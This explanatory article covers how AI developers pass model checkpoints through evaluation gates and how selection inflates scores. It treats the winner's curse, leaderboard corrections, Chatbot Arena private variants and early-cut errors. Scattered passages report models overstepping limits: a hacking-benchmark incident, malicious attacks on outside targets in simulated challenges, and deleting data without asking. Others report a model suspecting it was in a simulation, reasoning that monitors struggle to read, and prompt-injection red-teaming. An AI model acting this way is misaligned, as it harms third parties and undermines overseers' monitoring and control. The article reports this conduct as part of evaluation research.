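# How sequential gates and elimination stages change which AI models get deployed

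## What does a model pass through between training and release?

An AI developer that trains a large model ends up with many versions of it and releases one. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts gradually over weeks or months. Along the way the developer saves copies, called checkpoints, which each behave a little differently. For example, one may write better code and another may be less inclined to flatter. Further training runs with other data or settings produce more checkpoints. A candidate is any version that the developer might still release, and a gate is any test or review that a candidate must pass before it moves on.

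The gates determine which candidate the public gets, but they rely on imperfect evidence. A test covers only a few hundred or a few thousand of the tasks a model could be given, and outside testers may have only days with a model. The outcome therefore depends partly on luck. It also depends on the order of the gates and on whether the developer retrains, retests or drops a candidate that fails.

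### From checkpoint to product

Developers usually run cheap tests before expensive ones. They start with automatic benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks that a program can mark, which they can run on many checkpoints. The checkpoints that score better go on to head-to-head comparisons, in which a person or another model reads two answers to the same prompt and picks one. Safety evaluations then measure how a candidate handles harmful requests or tempting shortcuts, and human or automated red-teamers deliberately try to make it misbehave. Employees use the remaining candidates, under restrictions at first. A small share of customers may try them next, before someone makes the final decision about release. Developers merge, repeat and reorder these steps, so their exact procedures differ from this sketch.

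OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides the path more coarsely, into research, internal deployment and external deployment. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, met obstacles in all three. During the summer, earlier OpenAI models had seriously exceeded their permitted limits while attempting a hacking benchmark, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the models it meant to deploy next and put its largest planned run on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). By late September, OpenAI wanted to go further and put a gate inside training itself. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation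 before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the launch, describes two more gates before employees could use Astra models broadly as coding agents, which write and run code on their own. The first was a new set of "blocking" alignment evaluations, which test whether a model keeps to the limits that its developers and users set. A version had to pass these before internal use could begin. The second was an initial period of restricted deployment.

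The argument for gates this early predates Astra. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that a model available only to employees may still be misused or act against its developer's wishes, and that thieves may steal its weights. The 2026 essay *Beware delaying public deployment* adds that withholding a model from the public is a poor safety strategy if development and internal use continue. One of its examples is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had by then kept from general release for four months.

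Internal use also tests a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks had exposed failures that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, improved the model's alignment, and added monitoring before restoring limited access.

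OpenAI ran several kinds of safety evaluation on Astra. It switched off the outer layers of protection and checked whether the model's responses broke its policies in conversations representative of difficult real traffic. It also took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, had both Astra and the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produce the next turn, and used a monitoring model to grade the results for misconduct from 0 to 4. In red-teaming, attacker programs probed the model over many turns and adapted to its replies. OpenAI counted a defence as successful only if it held through every attempt the attacker was allowed. The security company Gray Swan ran 1,810 curated attacks that hid malicious instructions in material the model had to read. It estimated that an attacker given 15 attempts per scenario would succeed at least once 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% of the time against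 Sol.

Outside testers work under tight limits. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, had three days with a "near-final, representative version" of Astra, according to the card, so its results are for a model similar to the one released. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 and based its assessment mainly on information from the developer, including scores on 212 benchmarks. For the earlier Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran 38 of its hardest software tasks and found that the tasks could not establish an upper bound on the model's abilities.

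Some customers test a model near the end of the process. The legal-software company Harvey compared Astra with Sol in early testing, and its head of applied research praises the result in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page, though OpenAI would be unlikely to publish an unfavourable trial there. Trials can also mislead. In April 2025, OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o partly on the basis of good results from a small group of users, then withdrew it within days. The last gate is a human judgement. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

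### Three kinds of gate

A gate can pass every candidate above a fixed threshold, regardless of how the others do. It can apply a relative cut and keep only the best few. Or it can compare each candidate with the incumbent, the model currently kept or deployed, and pass any that beat it.

Suppose four candidate models score 62, 66, 69 and 71, and the incumbent scores 70. A threshold of 65 passes three, a cut to the best two passes two, and comparison with the incumbent passes one. If the incumbent had scored 60, all four would have beaten it. A cut by rank always passes at least one model, even from a poor pool, while a fixed threshold may pass none.

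OpenAI's capability levels are fixed thresholds that, unusually, a model crosses by being dangerous. The Preparedness Framework forbids deployment of a model that reaches the "High" level until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risks, and at "Critical" it requires safeguards during development as well. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach Critical, for its ability to find and exploit unknown security flaws. OpenAI still released Astra two days later, with stronger protections.

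Astra's system card compares it with the incumbent model, Sol, on nearly every safety measure. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning gave monitors much less information than that of earlier models, but released Astra on the grounds that it was more likely than Sol to respect security and safety restrictions. Such comparisons can favor the new model. For example, OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts that try to talk a model out of its refusals) came from attacker programs instructed to break GPT models, and the company notes that low scores were to be expected for the older ones.

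Relative cuts are the hardest of the three to find in published documents, but they must be common. A developer makes such a cut whenever it picks one checkpoint from a training run for further work, whatever it calls the step.

### Two errors, and the size of chance

A gate can let an unfit candidate through (a false pass) or stop a fit one (a false fail). Both errors happen even when a test is fair and well built, because a benchmark score is an average over a sample of the tasks the model might meet, and a different sample would have given a different score.

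The standard error measures how much the score would typically change from one sample of test items to the next. For a test that marks each item right or wrong, it is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* is the number of items. At 70% correct on 500 items, the standard error is about 2 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, so the model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 74%. Halving the standard error requires four times as many items.

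Suppose the pass mark is 70% and a candidate counts as fit if its true rate is at least that. A model whose true rate is 68% will still pass about one time in six, and a model at 72% will fail about as often. Moving the pass mark reduces one of these errors but increases the other, and only a better measurement reduces both. If the developer raises the mark to 73%, the 68% model passes only about 1% of the time, but the 72% model fails two times in three.

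The difference between two models' scores includes the noise in both. If each model answers its own 500 items at around 70%, the standard error of the difference is about 2.9 points, so a 3-point lead is weak evidence that one model is better. Giving both models the same items helps, because a hard item tends to lower both scores. If the models are equally good and exactly one of them is right on 15% of the items, the standard error falls to about 1.7 points. OpenAI applies this kind of reasoning in places. It reports 95% intervals for its jailbreak tests and describes a drop in Astra's score on hateful image requests as not statistically significant. Chance could explain that drop, but so could a real decline too small for the test to detect.

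The formula accounts only for chance, but results also depend on how the test is configured and scored. Nineteen days after Astra's release, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because it had misconfigured the evaluation. HealthBench also tends to reward long answers, so OpenAI adjusts for length, which changes the order of the models on the main version of the test. The older GPT-5.5 leads Astra by 58.4 to 56.9 before the adjustment, and Astra leads by 58.3 to 56.5 afterwards. The adjustment is reasonable and OpenAI discloses it, but the model that survived a relative cut on that benchmark would have depended on whether the developer used the adjusted scores.

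A model can pass one test and fail another. OpenAI gave Astra near-impossible hacking problems and planted an off-limits system to see whether it would attack, and it never did. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, put Astra through simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions against targets outside its task, including attacks on open-source software projects. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, this happened in 2 of 500 runs. A gate that used only OpenAI's test would have missed this behavior. Astra often reasoned that the setting might be a simulation, however, so it is unclear how it would act in a real one.

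### Why there are stages at all

A developer has too little time and money to give every checkpoint every test before choosing one. Suppose a training run produces 80 checkpoints and an outside review takes ten business days, which is how long METR had access to Mythos 5.1. One team would need more than three years to review all 80 in turn. If a cheap benchmark first cuts the field to five, the reviews take ten weeks.

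Safety takes even more testing to measure, because the worst behaviour is rare. In the simulation of 54,218 staff coding tasks, OpenAI counted 34 flags at severity 3 or above for Astra and 73 for Sol, a gap too large to put down to chance. (Severity 3 covers acts a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.) At the same rates, a test of 500 tasks would produce no flags about 73% of the time for Astra and 51% of the time for Sol, and would usually fail to tell them apart. But running 54,000 simulated tasks on every checkpoint would take a lot of computing power. Internal use also adds to the computing load. OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models in training and evaluation took roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

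So cheap, weak tests come first and see the most candidates, while the strong tests see only what the weak ones let through.

### What developers disclose

System cards describe the released model in detail but say little about the other candidates from the same run. Astra's card, for example, reports that the model never followed improper instructions on a simulated message board, while Sol did in 52% of samples. But the card's section on internal deployment mentions blocking evaluations without listing the tests, the pass marks or the number of versions that failed. Developers rarely publish the figures that matter most for judging a selection process, which are how many candidates they tested and how many attempts each gate took. The cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra is one of the few failed candidates whose names are public.

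AI developers have model versions that they have not released. METR's testers compared Mythos 5 with "an early checkpoint" of Claude Mythos Preview, and in the spring of 2026 they had access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic disclosed a model more capable than Mythos 5 in a risk report. The risk report also covers a "Model 1", which is broadly similar to Mythos 5. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company did not expect to deploy Model 1 widely even among its own staff.

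The closest outside look at such versions is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR as saying that Anthropic gave METR access to internal data, including benchmark scores for internal models. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR was studying the speed of progress, but its chart of capability scores includes several unreleased models beside the public ones. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong noticed that two of them, "Model 2" and "Model 3 Early", share dates with public models, and took each to be another checkpoint of the same underlying model as its public counterpart. The scores in each pair differed by 1.6 to 1.7 points, which is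 about three weeks of progress at the recent rate and small compared with the chart's wide error bars.

This is a commenter's inference from a graph, and METR has not confirmed it. If it is right, at least two versions of some Claude models were run on a full set of benchmarks. It is unknown how many were dropped before that point. An outsider can work out a published score's standard error from the number of test items, but would also need the number of candidates to estimate how much selection has inflated the score.

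## How much of the winning candidate's lead is luck?

When a developer keeps the checkpoint with the highest score, that score probably overstates the checkpoint's quality. Each score depends on both quality and luck in which questions the test included, and a checkpoint that had both is more likely to come first. This overstatement is called the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize's value. Its size depends on how many candidates there are, how much they differ in quality, and how noisy the test is.

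### One round of selection

Suppose the checkpoints' true scores have a standard deviation of *s* around their average, and each measured score carries an independent error with a standard deviation of *e*. The measured scores then spread more widely than the true ones, with a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of *s*² + *e*². Reliability is the share of that variance that comes from real differences:

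reliability = *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)

If quality and error are both normally distributed, the best estimate of a checkpoint's true lead over the average is its measured lead multiplied by the reliability. The same rule applies to the winner, because each checkpoint's error is independent of the others'.

The size of the measured lead depends on the number of candidates. The highest of *N* draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, a certain number of standard deviations above the mean. Call that number *m*. It is 1.03 for four draws, 1.77 for 16 and 2.43 for 80. This gives two formulas:

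expected measured lead = *m* × √(*s*² + *e*²)

expected true lead = reliability × expected measured lead

If the true scores of 16 checkpoints have a standard deviation of 1 point and the test has a standard error of 2 points, roughly that of a 500-question test at 70% correct, the reliability is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. The measured scores have a standard deviation of √5, about 2.24 points, so the winner should score about 3.95 points above the average. Only a fifth of that lead, about 0.8 points, is real quality, and the other 3.2 points are luck. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) gives an equivalent formula and includes choosing the best of many checkpoints on one validation set as an example.

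The table repeats the calculation for other pools and tests, with the true spread always at 1 point.

| Checkpoints | Questions | Reliability | Measured lead | True lead | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 500 | 0.2 | 2.30 | 0.46 | 1.84 |
| 16 | 500 | 0.2 | 3.95 | 0.79 | 3.16 |
| 80 | 500 | 0.2 | 5.43 | 1.09 | 4.34 |
| 16 | 2,000 | 0.5 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 16 | 8,000 | 0.8 | 1.97 | 1.58 | 0.39 |

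Luck adds more to the winning score when there are more candidates, but the increase is slow. With twenty times as many checkpoints, it adds a little over twice as much. This still matters when two developers compare their best scores. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) simulated two systems with identical true performance. The system that chose its best result from a larger set of candidates reported the higher score, and the bias grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates.

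Lengthening the test from 500 to 8,000 questions halves the winner's measured lead but doubles its true lead. A developer may therefore have less reason for confidence in a checkpoint that leads by 4 points on a small test than in one that leads by 2 points on a large test.

Small tests are common. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) examines two programs, GEPA and SkillOpt, that repeatedly rewrite a model's instructions and keep the version that scores best. It estimates how much improvement would appear if no version were really better than the original. In a GEPA run with nine candidates and 100 questions, the best would typically look 2.6 points better. In a SkillOpt run with 20 evaluations on 50 questions, the typical false gain would be 6.2 points, and one time in 20 it would reach 9.8. These estimates don't account for each rewrite building on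 earlier ones, so they are only a rough guide.

A test's reliability depends partly on how much the models being compared differ, so a test with steady scores can still be unreliable. *Signal and Noise* (2025) compares 25 small language models trained on different data. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, scores changed little from one checkpoint to the next, but they also differed little between models. Both kinds of variation were larger on the science questions of ARC-Challenge. Late checkpoints from a single training run probably differ less than models trained on different data, so a test that separates those models well may be unreliable for choosing among the checkpoints.

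### Why the top scorer can still be the right choice

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the winner's curse affects any decision-maker who estimates the value of several options and picks the highest estimate, even if each estimate is right on average. The result does not depend on bell curves. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof. The chosen option has the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's. Its true value is at most as high as the best option's. The chosen option's estimate therefore exceeds its true value by at least as much as the best option's estimate exceeds the best option's true value. Because each estimate is right on average, the difference for the best option averages zero, so the difference for the chosen option averages zero or more. It averages exactly zero only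 if the decision-maker is certain to pick the best option.

Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three options of equal value, each estimated with a standard error of 1. The winner's estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. This overstatement shrinks when the options really differ. When their true values are one standard error apart, it averages 0.54, according to the *Correction to* the article (Smith and Winkler, 2007). The original article gave 0.22 because of an error in the simulation. At that spacing, the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. When the true values are two standard errors apart, the overstatement falls to 0.21 and the decision-maker picks the best option 92% of the time.

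Picking the top scorer can therefore be a good decision even when its score is inflated. In the example of 16 checkpoints, picking the top scorer gains 0.8 points over the average, more than any other use of the same scores would. Picking at random would gain nothing, and a developer who knew the true scores would gain 1.77 points. If all the scores have the same margin of error, correcting for luck shrinks every lead by the same proportion and leaves the order unchanged.

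The harm from choosing the worse model also depends on the gap between the models' true success rates. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) simulated two models with true success rates of 50% and 50.5%, each tested on 500 tasks, and found that the worse model won 43% of the time. The winner's score exceeded its true success rate by 1.2 points on average, but a developer who chose the worse model would have lost only half a point of true success rate.

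The top scorer may not be the best choice when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose again that the true spread is 1 point. Checkpoint A scores 6 points above average on a small test with an error of 3 points, so its reliability is 0.1 and its estimated true lead is 0.6 points. Checkpoint B scores only 3 points above average, but on a larger test with an error of 1 point. Its reliability is 0.5 and its estimated true lead is 1.5 points, so B is the better choice. This could easily happen if a developer ran its full test suite on some checkpoints and a shortened version on others.

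Smith and Winkler recommend shrinking each lead in this way. This removes the bias completely if the developer knows the true spread, but the developer usually has to estimate it. If the developer overestimates the spread, it shrinks the leads too little and some of the inflation remains. The other remedy is to score the winner again on a fresh test set. Luck on the first set does not carry over to independently drawn questions, so the second score is right on average. But the developer cannot use the held-back questions to choose the winner, and the new score stays unbiased only until someone uses it to choose again.

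### Shared questions and shared judges

The calculation so far treated the errors in the checkpoints' scores as independent, as if each checkpoint had answered different questions. Developers normally give every checkpoint the same questions, so the error they share cancels out and only error that differs between checkpoints affects the selection.

This makes the same test much more useful. Suppose for any two of the 16 checkpoints, exactly one is right on 15% of the 500 questions. The error that affects the ranking falls from 2 points to about 1.2, and reliability doubles to 0.4. The winner's expected measured lead drops to 2.8 points, of which 1.1 are real.

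Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, measured the effect on real answers. They ran one 7-billion-parameter model in eight configurations, varying its prompts and the randomness of its answers, on 4,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge and reasoning benchmark. They treated the scores on all 4,000 questions as the true scores and simulated small tests by drawing questions at random.

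When all eight configurations answered the same 64 questions, the winner's score was on average 3.09 points above the true accuracy of the best configuration, and the selected configuration was only 0.44 points worse than the best one. When the 64 questions were instead split so that each configuration got eight of its own, the overstatement rose to 18.87 points and the gap between the selected and best configurations rose to 2.54. Part of the difference comes from sample size, since sharing let every configuration answer eight times as many questions. But a developer with a fixed number of questions has to choose between these two designs, and sharing inflated the winner's score less in all 220 comparisons that were precise enough to judge, by a median factor of nearly five.

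According to *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026), when candidates answer the same questions, most of the inflation in the winner's score builds up early, while the candidates are close, and further inflation is negligible once a leader has emerged. A developer should therefore trust the winner's score least when the candidates are nearly tied.

Adding more questions to a test does not reduce errors that come from the judge. Developers often use other models as judges, and a judge may give a candidate higher scores because of its style. Arbuzov calculated what happens when judges score 20 equally good models. With one judge, a winner whose true success rate is 50% would typically appear to have a rate of 89%. Averaging ten judges with unrelated biases reduces this to 66%. If the ten judges' biases are nearly the same (a correlation of 0.9), the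 figure is 74%, and adding more such judges cannot bring it below 71%. These results rest on assumed values for the judges' errors, which nobody has yet estimated from a real panel. Whatever those values are, if the same judges score a fresh test set, they will favor the same candidate again, and the second score will appear to confirm the first.

### How inflated are public leaderboards?

The best measurements of this inflation come from public leaderboards, where many finished models are tested on the same tasks. Xu and colleagues studied SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The February 2026 leaderboard they used had 173 entries, each a model paired with the software that lets it work as a coding agent. Two entries tied for first place, each solving 79.2% of the problems.

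To estimate how much of the lead was luck, the researchers drew 268 of the 500 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and ranked all 173 entries on the draw. They then measured how far the new winner's score on the draw exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They averaged this difference over 5,000 draws and scaled it down because a score on 268 tasks is noisier than one on 500. This kind of resampling is called a bootstrap. The usual version draws as many tasks as the benchmark contains, but it treats small chance gaps between near-equal models as real. Drawing fewer tasks makes the noise large enough to outweigh those gaps, as it would if the models were truly tied.

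The correction lowers the leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%, an estimated inflation of 0.9 points. This is about the size of a typical gain on the leaderboard, where the top score rose 13 times in 2025 by a median of 0.8 points. Seven of those rises were smaller than the estimated inflation, which makes them weak evidence of a better system. They may still reflect real improvements, because the previous record was inflated too and only the difference in luck between the old and new leaders affects the comparison.

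The order at the top was also uncertain. In the redrawn tests, the two leaders came first 30.5% and 29.0% of the time, and the third-placed entry 26.4%. Xu and colleagues put 13 entries in the leading group. Their report format, RULER, combines the corrected scores, each entry's chance of holding each rank, and the groups. They want leaderboards to publish it beside the raw ranking.

Across 14 benchmarks, the correction to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded 1 point on seven of them. It was smallest on WildBench, which has 988 prompts, and largest on the instruction-following part of LiveBench, which compared 81 models on only 50 tasks.

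To check the method, the researchers split each benchmark's tasks in half, picked the winner on one half and rescored it on the other, with 200 random splits per benchmark. The winner's score fell by 2.38 points on average. A correction calculated from the first half alone reduced the average error to 0.73 points. On SWE-bench Verified, it reduced the error from 1.96 points to 0.18.

The 0.9-point estimate for SWE-bench Verified may be too low. Halving the number of tasks multiplies the inflation by about 1.4, so a drop of 1.96 points on half the tasks implies about 1.4 points on all 500. A simulation the researchers fitted to the benchmark gave 1.41 points. Their own figure for first place alone, without averaging over the tie, is 1.12 points. Drawing fewer than 268 tasks gave even larger corrections.

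The method works less well in other cases. On LiveBench's instruction-following tasks, the winner's score fell by 7.83 points between the two halves, and the correction accounted for only 4.61 of them. When one model is far ahead, the method can also correct for luck when there was none. Larger benchmarks would reduce the need for correction, but they would require many more tasks. If the top models are equally good, halving the inflation takes four times as many tasks, and Xu and colleagues estimate that SWE-bench Verified would need about 2,500 tasks to reduce it to half a point.

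The correction covers only selection on the leaderboard. If a developer privately tested 30 versions and submitted the best, the other 29 do not appear in the data, so the correction cannot account for them.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Developers tested many versions privately on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the votes determine each model's rating. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) sampled these contests between January and March 2025 and identified the developers behind the unnamed models. They found 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and ten from Google. Including the Arena's separate leaderboard for image tasks, Meta had 43. A developer could see the results for all its variants, release one, and leave the other scores unpublished.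 Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with these companies and had its own models on the site.

The researchers could not see the private scores, so they do not know how much any company gained. To find out what gains were possible, they entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling the Arena that they were the same. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, a gap due entirely to luck, and four other models ranked between them. The researchers also entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. This gap is about twice its standard error, so it probably includes some real difference in quality.

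The paper also simulates the advantage of testing more variants, but it reports the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. The simulated variants differed in true skill, so part of either gain would be a real improvement from having more models to choose from.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the site, objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily, and that this spread determined the gain. It put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said the effect would fade to zero as new votes came in. It also noted that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, that any developer could test variants, and that helping developers find their best model was "a good thing".

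Much of this is correct, but the overlapping intervals do not answer the complaint. Nobody disputed that the 17-point gap was noise. The complaint was that a developer with many variants can pick the one whose score noise happened to raise. The formula for the winner's curse gives a rough estimate of that advantage. If the intervals for the two copies are the usual 95% ones, each score had a standard error of about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical models would gain around 21 points from luck alone. That is twice LMArena's estimate and much less than the simulation's. LMArena's lower figure implies a standard error of about 5 points, so most of the disagreement about luck is over how precisely the Arena had measured each variant before the developer chose.

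The Arena first defended itself by pointing out that it published scores only for the models developers released. The blogger Simon Willison replied that this missed the most interesting point, because a company could still enter dozens of models and release whichever scored highest.

*Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena's policy of April 2026, still lets developers test several unreleased variants and get the results privately, but it now marks the released model's score as preliminary until enough fresh votes have come in. Fresh votes are the right remedy because they play no part in the selection. If the old votes stay in the average, though, some of the luck remains. Pooling 2,000 votes from before a model's release with 2,000 from after would remove only about half of it. The policy does not require developers to say how many variants they tried.

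## What is lost when candidates are cut early on a weak test?

Fresh test items can correct an inflated score, but only for a candidate that is still under consideration. If a developer scores 16 checkpoints on a weak test and drops 12, the result is final for those 12, even if better evidence would have changed the ranking. A later gate can catch an unfit candidate that passed by mistake, but it can't correct the mistake of dropping a fit one, because the dropped candidate never reaches that gate.

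False fails are also hard to notice. An unfit model that passes may cause visible trouble later, but nobody finds out how a dropped checkpoint would have done. A developer could lose good candidates at the same early gate for years without knowing it.

### How often chance removes the best candidate

Suppose two checkpoints have true success rates of 70% and 68%, and each answers a separate set of 500 questions. The standard error of the difference between their scores is about 2.9 points, so the true gap is 0.7 standard errors, and the weaker checkpoint scores higher about one time in four. If the developer keeps both and later gives each 8,000 questions, the weaker one scores higher about one time in 300. But if the developer drops the lower scorer after the first 500 questions, the weaker checkpoint is still the one kept about one time in four, however good the later test is.

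In a larger pool, more candidates can outscore the best one by chance. Among the 16 checkpoints from the previous section, tested at a reliability of 0.2, the truly best one is on average 1.77 points above the pool's mean, which is less than the test's standard error of 2 points. To survive a cut to four, it has to outscore at least 12 of the other 15. Its chance of doing so is about 55% under a normal approximation, compared with 25% if the four were picked at random.

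Losing a good checkpoint early does less harm than it might seem, because other good ones usually survive. Using a perfect test to pick the best of the four survivors would yield a checkpoint about 1.5 points above the pool's mean, compared with 0.8 points for picking the top scorer on the weak test alone.

The statistician William Cochran worked out the general theory of selection in stages in *Improvement by Means of Selection* (1951). Plant breeders face the same problem when they grow many varieties in small trials, keep the promising ones and test those again. Suppose that true quality and the scores on two tests are jointly normal. Let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be the correlations of each test's score with true quality (the square roots of the reliabilities), and let *k*₁ and *k*₂ be the two pass marks, in standard deviations above the original pool's mean. The candidates that pass both tests then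 have an average true lead, in standard deviations of true quality, of

[*r*₁ φ(*k*₁) *Q*₁ + *r*₂ φ(*k*₂) *Q*₂] / *p*

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve and *p* is the share of candidates that pass both tests. *Q*₁ is the chance that a candidate scoring exactly the pass mark on the first test passes the second, and *Q*₂ is the chance that a candidate scoring exactly the pass mark on the second test passes the first.

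The table applies this formula to a large pool of candidates, of which the developer finally keeps one in 16. The true spread is 1 point. The weak test has a reliability of 0.2 and the strong test 0.8, and their errors are independent.

| Design | Share taking the strong test | Average true lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak test only | None | 0.88 |
| Weak test keeps 1 in 8, strong test keeps half | 1 in 8 | 1.38 |
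| Weak test keeps 1 in 4, strong test keeps 1 in 4 | 1 in 4 | 1.60 |
| Strong test only | All | 1.76 |

A moderate cut on the weak test preserves about 91% of the possible gain with a quarter of the strong testing. A harsher cut halves the strong testing again but preserves only 78% of the gain. So a weak test can be a useful first gate if the developer doesn't eliminate too many candidates with it. But these figures assume that the weak test's only fault is noise.

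### When the early measure tracks the wrong thing

A longer test makes scores depend less on which questions happen to be included, but scores also vary by chance during training. *Signal and Noise* found that the ARC-Challenge scores of a model with 1 billion parameters spanned 1.7 points across its last 30 checkpoints, even though the questions stayed the same. Averaging each model's scores over several late checkpoints reduces this variation.

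The problem is worse when the early test measures something other than final quality, because lengthening the test then only makes the developer more confident in the wrong ranking.

Developers often make their first cuts before the real candidates exist. They train small models on several mixtures of data, called data recipes, and use the winning recipe for the large run. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) tested this practice by training 1,050 models on 25 recipes, at 14 sizes and with three random seeds. Ranking the recipes with 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted the better of two recipes at 1 billion parameters about 80% of the time. Eight methods of extrapolating from several small sizes did no better for the same computing power. The 80% includes easy comparisons between very different recipes, so the error rate among close contenders is probably higher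 than one in five. Chance in training also affects the results, and at 1 billion parameters the scores from repeat runs of some recipes had a standard deviation of up to 2 points.

Rankings were much easier to predict on some benchmarks than on others. Magnusson and colleagues could predict the rankings on ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, with about 1/100,000 of the computing power used for the target models. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, they did much better than guessing only when they used partly trained versions of the target models.

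How a developer scores the answers also matters. *Signal and Noise* ranked models with 150 million parameters by how many of the maths problems in Minerva MATH they answered correctly. This ranking agreed with the ranking at 1 billion parameters on 51% of pairs, about the same as a coin toss, because small models solve so few of these problems that their scores are mostly chance. Ranking the models by how much probability they gave to the correct answer raised agreement to 90%.

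Small experiments can also mislead because of how the developer trains the models. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on a public dataset, DCLM, and on a version with duplicates removed more strictly. The original dataset gave better results at one learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the weights, but the stricter version did better at a slightly higher rate.

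Their explanation considers a single step. Let *η* be the learning rate, *a* how closely the step's direction matches what would help on the validation data (data held back from training), and *c* how sharply the validation loss, a measure of error, curves along that direction. The step changes the loss by roughly

−*ηa* + *η*²*c*/2

A dataset with a higher *a* reduces the loss more when the steps are small. If it also has a higher *c*, it falls behind once the learning rate *η* exceeds 2(*a*₁ − *a*₂)/(*c*₁ − *c*₂). Wang and colleagues therefore suggest comparing datasets at a very small learning rate. The ranking of 23 recipes on small models then had a correlation above 0.95 with their ranking on 1-billion-parameter models, even though the researchers had tuned the larger models separately for each recipe.

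It is unclear up to what model size this works. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) argues that small experiments alone can't show that their results hold at a larger scale. Checking this requires training larger models.

Stopping full-sized runs early carries a similar risk, because their learning curves can cross. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights at each training step. Developers usually reduce the learning rate towards the end of training. While it fell, the curves of different optimizers sometimes crossed several times, so an optimizer that led partway through could finish behind.

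*Survey of Optimizers* (2026) explains the crossings by comparing training to a journey down a river valley. A high learning rate moves the model quickly along the valley but also makes it bounce between the steep sides, and the final decay in the rate stops the bouncing. An optimizer that tolerates a high rate may lead for most of the run, while another gains more from the decay. Under a common schedule that lowers the rate gradually throughout training, a checkpoint halfway through a short run is also not directly comparable to one at the same step of a run planned to be twice as long, because the first has already trained at lower rates.

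Some early rankings do hold. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) compared 100-million-parameter models that differed in warmup, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises. Their ranking was mostly the same before and after the final learning-rate decay, and where it changed, decay favored longer warmups. The experiment used only one random seed, but it suggests that the danger of cutting early depends on how the candidates differ.

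A ranking can also change from one stage of training to the next. Developers commonly train reasoning models first on worked examples (supervised fine-tuning) and then with reinforcement learning. Different teams may handle the two stages, and the first may hand over its best-scoring model. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters and found that this is often the wrong choice. For example, models trained for eight passes over the same examples scored higher after fine-tuning than those trained for two, but lower after reinforcement learning. In tests with one Llama model, scores after fine-tuning explained 43% of the variation in final scores. Among Qwen3 models, large improvements in the first score made no difference to the final one.

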